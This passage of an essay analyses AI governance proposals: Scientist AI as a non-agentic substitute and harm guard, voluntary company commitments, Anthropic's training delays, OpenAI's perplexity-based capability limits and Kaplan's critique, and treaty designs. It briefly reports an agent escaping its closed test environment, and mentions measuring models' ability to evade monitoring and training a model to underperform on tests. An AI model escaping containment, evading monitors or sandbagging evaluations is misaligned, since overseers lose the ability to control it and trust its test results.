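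This difference gives users a reason to undo the safety. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. A user could build a crude agent by asking a Scientist AI what to do next, carrying out the answer automatically and asking again. A rule against agents would have to cover such arrangements. But if governments enforced one, developers would have a much stronger reason to improve non-agentic systems, just as limits on CFCs gave companies a reason to finish developing substitutes.

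A good substitute also does not change C. A country that gave up agents would still have to worry that its rivals had kept them, and the more agents outperformed Scientist AI, the more it would worry.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a second use for the system, as a guard that estimates whether an agent's next action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. This might make agents much safer. It would also make them more useful, which would raise B, and reduce the harm that a restriction could prevent, which would lower H. A government with a good guard would have less reason to accept limits on agents, and perhaps less need for them.

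### Promises that cost little

Companies and governments have also proposed limiting frontier AI directly while it is still valuable. The proposals closest to being carried out generally require the least.

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Amodei says it recommends something like Anthropic's policy of giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies give up some privacy and money but no capability. The accord works mainly through P, since a company that refused would annoy the White House. Auditors could also reduce C a little if their findings showed each company that the others were being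 careful.

Anthropic has given up slightly more. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them.

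Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances by about 14 points a year on its capability index. At that rate, a 14-day wait would hold the frontier back by at most roughly half a point, and a 90-day wait by three and a half, if all progress stopped. The effect of each wait should be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the older model, though a company that released several models a year would have to wait several times. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect a large loss.

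A law would be more useful to Anthropic than its own promise, because a law would also restrain its competitors. Anthropic's proposal is therefore meant to reduce C as well as the harm from AI that nobody has checked. Amodei wants outside evaluators to verify that companies comply, much as some banking supervisors work inside the banks they regulate. He admits that companies would need government help to coordinate on some of the most useful limits, because these are legally difficult to arrange.

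He also rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that this encourages its competitors to race too. If Mowshowitz is right, a two-week wait makes little difference to the outcome.

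### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

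The proposal is mainly an attempt to reduce C. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed test environment. It says that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of what OpenAI has given up so far. The proposal could still hold companies back if they agreed on a number and then failed to develop the safeguards. OpenAI has also called for an international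 body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Models read text in small pieces. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first piece, p₂ to the second, and so on for N pieces, its loss is

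L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three faults with perplexity as the basis for a limit. It misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when they practise tasks and receive rewards for doing well. The Chinese news site Phoenix gives the comparison in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

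| OpenAI model | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 |
| o1 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, although o1 was far more capable. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. If governments had adopted such a limit a few years ago, they would have acted early but restricted the wrong measure.

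Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people want. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

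He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry people, but companies could game them too, for instance by training a model to do badly on the tests. Better measures would help each company trust that the others were complying, which again reduces C. They would also make the limit harder to avoid, so companies would give up more by obeying it.

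### Agreements between states

Patell and Guest examine a strategy in which the United States would keep powerful AI but give up using it to threaten other countries' survival. They argue that this option is worth weighing against others, not that it is the best. Besides promises that would hurt the United States if it broke them, they discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make such threats very difficult or impossible to carry out, even for a later government that wanted to. The United States might require its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or build limits into the hardware. The aim would be to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war. They think even imperfect guarantees could work, because a rival that is already unsure whether AI can give anyone decisive power needs less reassurance.

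A proposed treaty would require much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them, to reduce C. People could keep using safe existing AI, to reduce B.

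B would be fairly small at first, because users would keep the models they had, but it would grow every year the treaty lasted. If today's model is worth 90 and the next would be worth 100, users give up 10. If unrestricted development would have produced a model worth 200 two years later, they give up 110. The pressure to leave the treaty might grow more slowly than B, since nobody would have seen the better model, but governments would probably guess that it was possible.

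Large data centres are hard to hide, as battleships were in the 1920s, so rivals could detect some kinds of cheating without entering each other's buildings. Better algorithms are easier to hide. If they halved the computing needed to reach a given capability every year, a limit on computing would have to fall to one thirty-second of its original level within five years to keep that capability out of reach. Inspectors checking chips might also learn military secrets from them, the danger that Coe and Vaynman think has prevented most arms control.

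Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though new methods could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Inspections and access to older models can reduce what a government expects to lose, but the United States and China would still give up the most valuable AI either of them could build. To agree to that, both would have to believe that building it would harm them more than giving it up.
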